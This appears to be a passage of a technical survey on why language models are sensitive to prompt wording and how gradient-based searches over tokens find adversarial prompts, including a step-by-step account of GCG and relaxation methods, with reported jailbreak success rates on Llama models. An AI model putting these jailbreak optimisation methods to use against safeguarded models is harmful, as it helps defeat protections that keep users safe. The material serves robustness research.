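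The risk of a cascade grows with output length. In *Vega-Fafnir*, rounding alone had changed 32% of 150 outputs by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. A constant risk of 0.6% per token would produce 32% and 54%, so it would account for most of the growth. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, only 6% of outputs had changed after 100 tokens. The number format probably explains much of the difference, because that study used a 16-bit format that keeps more digits than the BF16 used in *Vega-Fafnir*.

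Many changed tokens hardly matter. About two thirds of the diverged texts in *Text Speeding Itself Up* later shared a run of eight tokens with the original. But some tokens change the rest of the text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes down the current year before naming the British head of state. If it writes 2021 instead of 2024, it will name a different monarch. Similarly, a story in which somebody wakes up in a hotel continues differently from one that begins in a spaceship. The paper's hypothesis is that forks also occur at less obvious words, such as "a" in place of "the".

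Two answers can reach the same conclusion in different words, and *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* measures agreement in wording and agreement in conclusion separately. A prompt edit that doesn't change a model's multiple-choice answer may still lead it to write a completely different essay.

### The distance between equivalent prompts

Near ties cannot fully explain the sensitivity, because equivalent prompts often produce very different probabilities. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared pairs of prompts that asked the same science question in different templates. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 between the two prompts, which corresponds to a factor of 12 in the probability.

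Their explanation uses the hidden state, the vector that the model has computed for a position by a given layer. From that layer on, the model is a function that takes a hidden state $h$ and returns the log probability of a token $y$. Let two equivalent prompts have hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$. If these are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0).$$

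The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. It follows that, approximately,

$$\left|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\right| \le \left\|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\right\| \cdot \left\|h_1 - h_0\right\|.$$

For example, a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 70 give a bound of 3.5, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of up to 33. If either number were close to zero, the probability could barely change.

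Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They combined the 12 templates from *ProSA* with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, and also used 500 open-ended instructions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose across the layers, as it did in all 11 models.

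For comparison, Liu and Chu trained an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models instead move equivalent prompts apart, so nothing keeps the outputs similar.

They also compared kinds of edits by how far each moved the hidden state. Typos usually moved it furthest, followed by formatting errors such as extra spaces or a wrong capital letter, and then paraphrases. The paraphrases replaced one to three words and kept most of the tokens, whereas a typo often splits a word into different tokens. This order is consistent with *Brittlebench*, where damaged words reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did. Their comparison of synonyms with changes in word order is unusable because the main text and the appendix report opposite results.

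### Weaknesses of the distance explanation

A high upper bound permits a large change in probability but does not show that one happens. The change also depends on the angle between the gradient and the difference $h_1 - h_0$. If the two are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1, the bound of 3.5 in the example corresponds to an actual change of 0.35. A model could move equivalent prompts far apart in directions that don't affect the answer.

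The first-order expansion is also reliable only for small distances, but the argument applies it to distances that turned out to be large. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

Some of the growth in distance may occur only because the vectors get longer. Each layer of a language model adds to the hidden state, which tends to lengthen it, and two vectors at a fixed angle move apart as they lengthen. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language models' vectors can't have been scaled this way, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. This weakens the apparent contrast between the image classifier, which clusters its inputs, and the language models, which disperse them.

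The 12 templates also differ in more than wording. Some end with the cue "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token. Others stop after the last option, where a line break or an explanation would be just as natural. A model that gives the letters different probabilities in these two cases is arguably responding correctly to the prompt.

The same problem affects another of Liu and Chu's results. They split the variance of the next token's logit into a part due to the template and a part due to the question, and the template's share was larger in every model except GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. But a template that raised the logits of A, B, C and D by 5 each would add a lot of variance without changing which letter has the highest logit. The result shows that templates strongly affect the logits, but not necessarily that they affect the choice of answer more than the question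 does.

The bound correlates with PromptSensiScore, *ProSA*'s measure of how much results change across prompts. The correlation holds within each model family, but each family has only two or three models. None of the 11 models is near the size of a current commercial one.

### Setting the distance to zero

Liu and Chu tested the cause directly by steering, which means altering a model's hidden states while it runs. They ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt so that the distance between the two was zero, and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The difference fell in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice tests, and it always fell more when they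 replaced the state at a later layer.

Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that distance causes the sensitivity. But the intervention itself produces part of the drop. Copying one prompt's state into the other makes the two runs more alike whatever caused them to differ, and copying at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which they can separate again. A stronger test would shorten the distance without copying in the other prompt's state, or compare the result with that of moving the state equally far in a random direction.

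The experiment is more informative about where in the model the difference lies. The copy presumably replaced the hidden state at only the last position, since replacing it at every position would have removed the whole difference. If so, that vector carries about a third of the difference a quarter of the way through the model and about 70% three quarters of the way through. The rest reaches the output when later layers draw information from earlier positions.

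### Weak task signals

A more specific explanation is that some wordings activate the right task too weakly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for evidence of this in attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information between positions in the text. They converted each head's output into scores for each word in the vocabulary. When the prompt asked for the capital of Japan, some heads produced words such as "cities", and when it asked for an antonym, some produced "opposite". These heads thus represent the task, while other heads retrieve the answer.

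In Llama 3.1 8B, on average 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few solved examples. Successful prompts activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than failed prompts. To test whether this difference caused the failures, Yang and colleagues replaced the heads' output on failed prompts with their average output on successful prompts, and scaled it up. This corrected some of the failures. As the task signal increased, more of the retrieval heads produced the right answer.

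In a related experiment, the researchers inserted the heads' average outputs into prompts that gave only the subject, such as "Japan:", with no task. Outputs from a similar task, naming the country's currency, did not have the same effect as outputs from the correct task. The share of performance recovered ranged from 10% to 90% across 17 tasks, so the mechanism accounts for most of the performance on some tasks but little of it on others.

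Ambiguous examples can weaken the model's signal for the intended task. Yang and colleagues gave the model a list that paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, and then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the missile example also fits "country of origin", and the model answered "America". Such examples activated the heads for the unintended task and reduced the activity of those for the intended one. This fits well with near ties, since a weaker task signal would leave a smaller gap between the right answer and other answers. The study used only tasks with a simple one-word description and did not test typos or stray spaces.

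Separators may work in a similar way, by making it more or less clear where one example ends. Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of keys with their values and had it look up the value of one key. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator, and its attention score for the correct key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. This is a correlation, because the separator changed both attention and accuracy, and nobody altered attention alone.

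Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator, to remove the ambiguity, raised average accuracy over all separators on the common-sense test from 29.9% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52.2% to 77.8% for the 70B version. Qwen2.5 7B, which had less to gain, improved from 81.7% to 83.1%. Uncertainty about the format seems to have caused a large part of the Llama models' losses on that test. On ARC-Challenge, the gains were only 1.5 to 5 points.

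*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) also suggests that ambiguity contributes to the sensitivity. Among 132,000 prompt variants, those with precise technical terms and explicit instructions had less variable results, and a program that added such features reduced the variance in coding tasks by up to 40.7%. The paper also found that the best-performing prompts had the least variable results, but this is partly because the variance of a right-or-wrong result falls from 0.25 at a success rate of 50% to under 0.05 at 95%.

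### Changes that leave the answer intact

A model's internal computation can change even when its answer does not. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured this by masking words in the question. Suppose the score for the right answer is 0 with two words masked, 0.2 with only the first visible, 0.3 with only the second visible, and 2.0 with both. The pair then has an interaction of 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.5, the part of the score that needs both words. In general, the interaction of a set of words $S$ is

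$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S'),$$

where $v(S')$ is the score with only the words in $S'$ visible.

Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models with prompts that differed only in template details, such as capital letters and separators. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When a template change altered the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

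Interactions were more stable in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, and in larger models than in smaller ones of the same series. Including a single solved example in the prompt also made them considerably more stable. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, had less stable interactions, perhaps because a new template can change which parts a token passes through. The stabilising factors mainly affected interactions between a few words, while those involving more than two thirds of the words stayed unstable.

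Some of that contrast may come from the formula. Computing an interaction among ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so independent errors in the scores would grow by a factor of 32, compared with 2 for a pair. The formula is less likely to explain the improvement from instruction tuning and greater size, since it is the same for every model.

### Training on many wordings

Su and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.2 3B less sensitive by training it on instructions with randomly varied separators, but it remained as sensitive as before. Exposure to more formats should help if models are sensitive because they saw some formats far more often than others in training. The researchers suspect it didn't help here because the training data contained no solved examples like those the separators divide in the test.

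In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) trained four base models on 48 datasets, most with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with tasks and templates that the models had not seen. The score was the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template, and also how much the score on each question varied across templates, leaving out questions that the model always got wrong.

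The thesis first shows that sensitivity depends heavily on the combination of template and question. On average, a fixed ranking of templates from good to bad left 54% of the gap between the best and worst score on a question unexplained. Near ties would produce this pattern, because the template would determine the model's choice on questions where it scored the top answers almost equally. HellaSwag was an exception, as some templates did badly on nearly all questions.

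Training on more templates generally improved the average score and stability of the two smaller models, with diminishing returns. Carefully choosing a single template did not work as well, and the best template for one model was often not the best for another. Training on many templates helped more when the test reused those templates, so models learn to ignore familiar variations better than new ones.

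A possible obstacle is that different wordings push a model's weights in different directions during training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients with respect to the weights were compared across five templates. For 57% of the weights, at least one template's gradient would raise the weight while another's would lower it, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. Random signs would produce such conflicts for 94% of the weights, and overall the gradients pointed in broadly similar directions.

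Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest 20% of the entries in each template's gradient, takes a vote on the sign for each weight, and averages only the entries with the winning sign. If three templates have gradients of 3, 2 and −1 for a weight, the ordinary average is 1.33 and Prompt-TIES gives 2.5. The table compares Prompt-TIES with training on one template per dataset and with training on all the usable templates in random order. Variance is calculated for each question and then averaged, and the gap is the difference in points between the best and worst templates.

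| Model | Variance, one template | Variance, many templates | Variance, Prompt-TIES | Gap, one template | Gap, many templates | Gap, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.149 | 0.114 | 0.067 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.056 | 25.5 | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 23.6 | 22.0 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 33.1 |

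On the two small models, Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance per question. When answers are scored right or wrong, a variance of 0.149 means that 18% of the templates give the less common result, and a variance of 0.067 means that 7% do. The gap between the best and worst templates was hardly smaller than with ordinary training on many templates. More stable answers were also not always better. Llama 3.2 1B's average score was 50.0 with Prompt-TIES and 52.2 with ordinary training on many templates, and on one question that Sadrieh inspected, Prompt-TIES had made the model wrong under every template.

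Prompt-TIES had little or no advantage on the 8-billion-parameter models. For these, Sadrieh trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, and suspects that voting on each number does not work well in that setting. The results for Qwen3 8B need particular caution because its output layer was left out of the training. Even where Prompt-TIES worked, the experiment does not prove that conflicting gradients cause prompt sensitivity, because the method also discards small entries and makes larger updates.

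One training method adds a penalty whenever equivalent prompts lead to different output probabilities. On the Llama models, it made the probabilities more consistent for the training templates, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks.

The other method is relevant to Liu and Chu's argument because it pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together and pushes those of different questions apart. Sadrieh applied it at the last token of the prompt in the two small models. The hidden states of equivalent prompts were then more similar than those of different questions by 0.61, compared with 0.21 and 0.08 in a version that aligned the states at the end of the answer. The models' scores did not become more stable, and Qwen3 0.6B's average fell by 4.4 points. This counts against distance as the main cause of sensitivity, though Sadrieh measured the angle between hidden states and Liu and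 Chu measured the distance.

Instruction tuning helps, but models remain sensitive to the prompt template. Training on many templates raised the average score of the four models in Sadrieh's thesis by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on the first template alone. But across the methods in the thesis, the gap between the best and worst template still equaled 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B.

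Model size also has a mixed effect. The larger models in Sadrieh's thesis varied much less on individual questions, consistent with Qin and colleagues' results. But in Cao and colleagues' test of worst wordings, which Sadrieh cites, the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's scores with its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

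## The mathematics of gradient search over tokens

Rewording experiments usually test at most a few hundred versions of a prompt, but the number of possible adversarial prompts is far larger. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, 20 free positions allow $128{,}000^{20}$, or roughly $10^{102}$, different strings. Practical methods therefore start from one string and improve it step by step. The smallest step swaps one token for another, and there are 20 × 128,000 = 2.56 million ways to do that. A computer that measured the loss of 1,000 prompts per second would need 43 minutes to try every swap and about 99 years to try every pair of swaps.

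A single gradient computation estimates the effect of each of the 2.56 million swaps without testing them individually. The estimates can be badly wrong because a swap is a large change.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) derived the estimate for classifiers that read text letter by letter, and later methods apply it to tokens. It starts from the one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Let $E$ be the table of embeddings, with row $E_v$ for token $v$. Multiplying the one-hot vector by $E$ gives the same embedding as looking up the token's row. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a derivative, as *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) points out.

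Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the one-hot entry for token $v$ is $E_v \cdot g_i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1, so to first order

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx E_b \cdot g_i - E_a \cdot g_i = (E_b - E_a) \cdot g_i.$$

The predicted change is the gradient times the difference between the two embeddings. Liu and Chu's analysis of equivalent prompts uses the same first-order expansion, with hidden states in place of embeddings.

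All candidates for a position share the term with $E_a$, so ranking them requires only the products $E_b \cdot g_i$. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found that this takes less compute than running the model once more. Ebrahimi and colleagues combined the estimate with beam search, which keeps the best few partly edited texts at each stage. Keeping ten texts over five edits would take about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Measuring every possible swap in a 20-token prompt would take 10 × 5 × 2.56 million = 128 million forward passes.

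### How the estimate goes wrong

Suppose an embedding is a single number $e$ and the loss is $(e^2-1)^2$, which is zero at $e = 1$ and $e = -1$. The current token is at 0.5, where the loss is 0.56 and the gradient, $4e(e^2-1)$, is −1.5. The vocabulary has three other tokens.

| Candidate's embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.75 | −3.19 | 64 |
| 1.1 | −0.90 | −0.34 | 0.04 |
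| −1 | +2.25 | 2.81 | 0 |

The estimate puts the candidates in exactly the wrong order. Two of the predicted losses are negative, even though the loss is a square and can't be negative. For a token at 0.6, the estimate would have been accurate, with the predicted and true losses both rounding to 0.41. Adding the second derivative changes the predictions to −6.31, −0.52 and 1.69, which are still in the same wrong order.

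Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the problem of long steps is the same. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Functional Homotopy* that if the loss is linear, the token with the best gradient entry is the best swap for its position. Goodfellow and colleagues' method for images is optimal under the same assumption, which nearly holds there because each pixel changes so little. A token, however, can only be replaced whole. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, such as making a position 99.9% "cat" and 0.1% "dog". No text corresponds to that input, the model was never trained on it, and the loss may not change linearly from there to "dog". When Wang and colleagues measured the true effects of swaps, the gradient ranked the swaps only slightly better than chance.

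The effect of a swap at one position can also depend on swaps at other positions. Suppose the current loss is 5, either of two swaps alone raises it to 6, and both together lower it to 1. Adding up the separate effects predicts a loss of 7. Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after every edit, so each estimate takes the earlier edits into account. But neither of these two swaps would look worth making first, because each raises the loss on its own. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* offers one remedy for word replacements.

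*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) uses gradients only to pick which words to change, then tests every combination of their replacements. This is practical for a few words, but five words with ten options each make 100,000 combinations.

If no single swap lowers the loss, the prompt is at a local minimum, and a search that accepts only improvements stops there. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Wallace and colleagues searched for words that mislead a classifier. They restarted the search several times and reached similar losses each time, which they take as a sign that many solutions exist. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that strongly activates one internal feature of a language model, and found that the result depended heavily on the starting prompt. Their parallel searches often ended with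 very different losses.

The tokens found by a search may change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "jui" followed by "cy", which spell "juicy", a word the tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". About 2% of the tokens in the paper's attacks changed this way, and the texts still misled the classifier. If 2% of tokens changed independently, a 20-token string would have a 33% chance of at least one change, and such changes may be more likely to stop an attack that must force an exact output than one that must cause a wrong label. Wallace and colleagues convert the string to text and tokenize it again after each swap, so they always measure the loss on the tokens the model would receive.

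### From HotFlip to GCG

HotFlip chose edits by their estimated effect alone. This often fooled a news classifier that read individual letters. Changing one letter of "mood" made the classifier switch its label for a report about Soweto's 100th birthday from world news to science and technology. With beam search, Ebrahimi and colleagues got the classifier to choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. Replacing whole words was harder, and when they required each replacement to keep the meaning, they succeeded on only 41 sentences, or 2%.

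Wallace and colleagues searched for a universal trigger, a short string that has the same effect on any input. They used the gradient, averaged over a batch of inputs, to pick the 20 or so best candidates for a position, then measured the loss of each. This worked much better than simply using the top-ranked candidate. Adding three words lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried taking a small step along the gradient and moving to the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly, likely in part because the nearest token after a small step is often still the old one.

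*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same idea to find helpful prompts. Its models fill in a blank in a text, and the search looked for prompt words that would make the model's answer show whether a film review was positive. At each step, the search used the gradient to shortlist $k$ tokens for one position, ran the model once with each on a separate batch of reviews, and kept the best. The resulting prompts were mostly nonsense, but with them the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

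At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and compares swaps only there, so it wastes the step if that position has no good swap. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which differs only in comparing swaps from all positions. With the same number of loss measurements per step, this change raised the share of exact target strings forced on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, from 25% to 88%.

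### One step of GCG

Suppose the target is a pair of random tokens, and the search controls 20 tokens of the prompt. With Zou and colleagues' settings, each step works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and target, compute the token-forcing loss, and run backpropagation. This gives one gradient entry for every token at every position, 2.56 million in all.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. That makes 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
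3. Draw 512 of these at random and make a copy of the prompt for each, with that one token changed.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and measure the true loss of each.
5. Adopt the copy with the lowest loss.

To activate an internal feature instead, as Cardoso and colleagues did, the searcher replaces the token-forcing loss with the negative of the feature's activation. The other steps stay the same.

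In the one-dimensional example, a shortlist of two would contain the tokens at 3 and 1.1. The token at 3 has the better estimate, but measuring both losses shows that 1.1 is better, so the search moves there. The gradient at 1.1 is +0.92, so the token at −1 now has the best estimate, and the next step brings the loss to zero. Measuring losses lets GCG correct a wrong ranking within the shortlist, but it can't recover a good swap that the gradient left out.

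Since the gradient only builds the shortlist, a rough gradient may be enough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces backpropagation with a predicted gradient and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The random draw is also unlikely to miss all the best swaps. Any given swap on the shortlist has only about a 10% chance of being tested in a step, but the chance that all 512 draws miss the best 1% of the shortlist is about 0.6%.

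GCG adopts the best of the 512 copies even if it is worse than the current prompt. This lets the search leave a local minimum, but the last prompt may not be the best one found. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which uses GCG to look for a prompt that matches a given picture, returns the best prompt from the whole run of 3,000 steps.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 measurements each, so one search took 256,000 runs of the model. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reached the same total with 1,000 steps of 256 measurements. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues assume that a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. If so, the 500 backward passes in Zou and colleagues' search add very little. But counting passes can understate the time that gradients add. Wang and colleagues found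 that a step with gradients took 85% longer than one that drew its swaps at random.

The method can also search for a single string that works with several prompts or models. Zou and colleagues sum the gradients to make the shortlist and sum the losses to choose the swap. The models need to share a tokenizer, because otherwise the same entry in two gradients would refer to different tokens. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) adds warm starts, which begin the search from a promising prompt, and tests a smaller vocabulary.

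### Searching over mixtures of tokens

A continuous relaxation avoids swapping tokens during the search. Each position gets a weight $\pi_v \ge 0$ for every token $v$, with the weights summing to 1, and the model receives the mixed embedding $\sum_v \pi_v E_v$. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust all positions at once in small steps. At the end, the searcher has to turn the mixtures back into real tokens.

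A real token is a mixture with all its weight on one token, so the lowest loss over mixtures can never be higher than the lowest loss over real prompts, and it can be much lower. In the one-dimensional example, a mixture of 51% of the token at 3 and 49% of the token at −1 has an embedding of 1.04 and a loss of 0.007. Keeping only the token with the larger weight gives 3, and the loss rises to 64.

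Guo and colleagues approach this with GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which optimises a probability distribution over texts. Each position has a score $\Theta_v$ for every token, and each step draws random mixtures

$$\tilde\pi_v = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_v + \gamma_v)/T\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left((\Theta_u + \gamma_u)/T\right)},$$

where $\gamma_v$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $T$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the model mostly receives inputs that resemble real text. After the optimisation, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the distribution and stops at the first that works. Guo and colleagues warn that a drawn text can fail even when the optimised loss is low. Still, GBDA reduced the accuracy of most of the classifiers they tested to below 10%.

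Sampling texts works only if the distribution has nearly settled on one string. If each of 20 positions gives the intended token 90% probability, about 12% of the sampled texts will be the intended string, so 100 samples are plenty. At 50% per position, only about one in a million will be. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that nothing in the Gumbel method pushes the distribution to settle.

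According to Geisler and colleagues, PEZ, another method from 2023, rounds its continuous vectors to real tokens before every run of the model. The loss is therefore always measured on a real prompt, but the gradient again describes only the effect of small moves away from real tokens. In Zou and colleagues' tests, neither GBDA nor PEZ made the model produce even one exact target string.

Geisler and colleagues' own method applies projected gradient descent directly to the weights. A gradient step can leave weights that no longer add up to 1, such as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05. The first projection finds the nearest valid mixture by subtracting the same amount from each weight and setting negative results to zero, giving 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A second projection moves the weights away from an even mixture, for example to 0.8 and 0.2, to reduce their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. After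 each step, the method takes the token with the largest weight at every position, measures the loss of the resulting prompt, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss so far.

In one run, the projections cut the number of tokens with nonzero weight from about 65,000 to 10 per position. Ten options at 20 positions still allow $10^{20}$ strings, and the method sometimes takes many steps to find a better real prompt. Geisler and colleagues credit their success to careful control of the relaxation error, but their test of the entropy projection is weak evidence for that, because adding the projection lowered the mean loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01. They attribute most of the gain over GBDA to optimising the weights directly.

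Hu and colleagues also found that the loss rises sharply if the searcher converts the mixtures to tokens all at once. Their adaptive dense-to-sparse method restricts the mixtures gradually. After each step, it keeps only the $S$ largest weights at each position, where

$$S = e^{m}$$

and $m$ is the number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly. With ten wrong tokens, $S$ is about 22,000, which hardly restricts anything in a vocabulary of 32,000. With three wrong tokens it is 20, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a single real token. For values in between, the method mixes two limits. If one token is wrong, $S$ is 2.7, and 14 of 20 positions keep three weights while the other six keep two.

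Hu and colleagues also avoid the softmax formula that GBDA uses to keep the weights valid. Under softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so a token whose weight has fallen to 0.0001 barely responds to the gradient, even if it has become the best choice. Without softmax, the token's weight can recover in one step.

One search with this method runs 16 starting points for up to 5,000 steps each. Each step takes three passes, including one to test the real tokens, so the total is up to 240,000, close to GCG's. The relaxation progresses slowly once the loss is low, so a version that uses less compute runs only eight starting points, then refines the best result with 100 steps of GCG. This takes about 171,000 passes, two thirds of GCG's usual total.

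### Optimising the weights first

Wang and colleagues start by contrasting a model's inputs with its weights. For example, a model might have one weight $p$, one input $e$ and a loss of $(pe-1)^2$. If $p = 1$ and the current token is at $e = 0.5$, gradient descent can move $p$ smoothly to 2, where the loss is zero, but the input can only jump to the value of another token.

Functional homotopy starts the search on a model where it is easy and moves in steps to the model of interest. A homotopy is a continuous path from one function to another, in this case between the losses of the two models. The loss is $F(p, x)$ for weights $p$ and prompt $x$. The method first keeps a starting prompt fixed and trains the model until its loss on the target is low, saving the weights along the way as $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_t$, where $p_0$ are the original weights. It then works backwards from $p_t$, where finding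 a prompt is easy because the starting prompt nearly works already. The result becomes the starting point for $p_{t-1}$, and so on until the search reaches $p_0$. At each stage, the method tries random token swaps and uses no gradients over tokens.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model once for all their test requests and used a binary search to skip most of the saved intermediate models. They tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Within 1,000 iterations on Llama 2 7B, random swaps succeeded in 37.5% of cases on their own and in 99.5% with the intermediate models. On Llama 3 8B, the intermediate models raised the rate from 47% to 76.5%.

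These results are good evidence that the intermediate models supply better starting points, but weaker evidence that models with similar weights have similar solutions. For a fixed prompt, the loss changes continuously with the weights, but the best prompt can change abruptly. A prompt can work for a range of weights and then stop working, and the nearest replacement may be many token swaps away. Such changes could explain the lower success rate on Llama 3, though nobody tested this directly. The method also requires more than the usual white-box access, since the searcher has to train the model as well as compute its gradients.

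### A proof that the search can be hard

Wang and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, could also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a small neural network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and $k$ clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The network receives each variable as $x = 1$ or $x = 0$ and represents "not $x$" as $1 - x$. For each clause it adds up the three conditions and applies

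$$s(z) = \max(z, 0) - \max(z - 1, 0),$$

which is 0 if no condition holds and 1 if at least one does. The network's output $f$ is the negative of the number of satisfied clauses.

For the clauses "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C", setting A and B to true and C to false gives sums of 2 and 0, so $f = -1$. If C is also true, the sums are 3 and 1, so $f = -2$ and both clauses hold. In general, some input gives $f \le -k$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could always find the network's lowest output would solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

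A relaxation can also fail completely, as it does for this network. If every variable is a mixture with $x = 0.5$, every condition counts as 0.5, every clause sums to 1.5, and $f = -k$. The relaxed problem therefore has a perfect solution for every puzzle, including those with no real solution. Rounding the mixture gives no information about which assignment to choose.

The theorem rests on assumptions that limit what it implies for actual language models:

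- It concerns the worst case over all networks, with weights chosen to encode a puzzle. A model trained on text may have structure that makes the search much easier.
- The formal proof covers a network with one hidden layer and binary inputs. Wang and colleagues argue informally that a language model could contain such a network, since they assume nothing about its architecture.
- Hardness describes how the work grows as inputs get longer. At a fixed length of 20 tokens, trying all strings takes a number of steps proportional to the 20th power of the vocabulary size. That counts as polynomial, although $10^{102}$ steps are out of the question.
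- The proof requires the exact minimum. In 3-SAT with three different variables per clause, a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, so a fairly low value of $f$ is easy to reach. A search for an adversarial prompt may likewise need only a loss low enough for the target to appear.

Finding the best input to a network and finding its best weights are both NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains networks well. NP-hardness therefore doesn't explain why inputs are harder to optimise than weights.

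## Experiments that test how well token gradients guide the search

A gradient-based search can fail because no prompt of the permitted length works on the model, or because the optimiser missed one that does. The optimiser may miss a prompt because tokens are discrete and the gradient describes small steps that a search over tokens can't take, or because it uses a poor rule for choosing among token swaps. A success rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have tried to change one factor at a time. The clearest evidence is that the optimiser is at fault, since it often misses prompts that researchers know exist. The gradient is probably such a poor guide because tokens are discrete, though the evidence for this is less direct. The model's robustness also matters, but it depends more reliably on training than on size.

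### Predicted and true effects of a swap

The most direct test compares the gradient's ranking of token swaps with the swaps' actual effects. Cardoso and colleagues ran it on 50 internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, six earlier GCG searches had tried to find a prompt that activated it as strongly as possible at the last token. The researchers used the best and worst of the six, for a total of 100 recorded searches.

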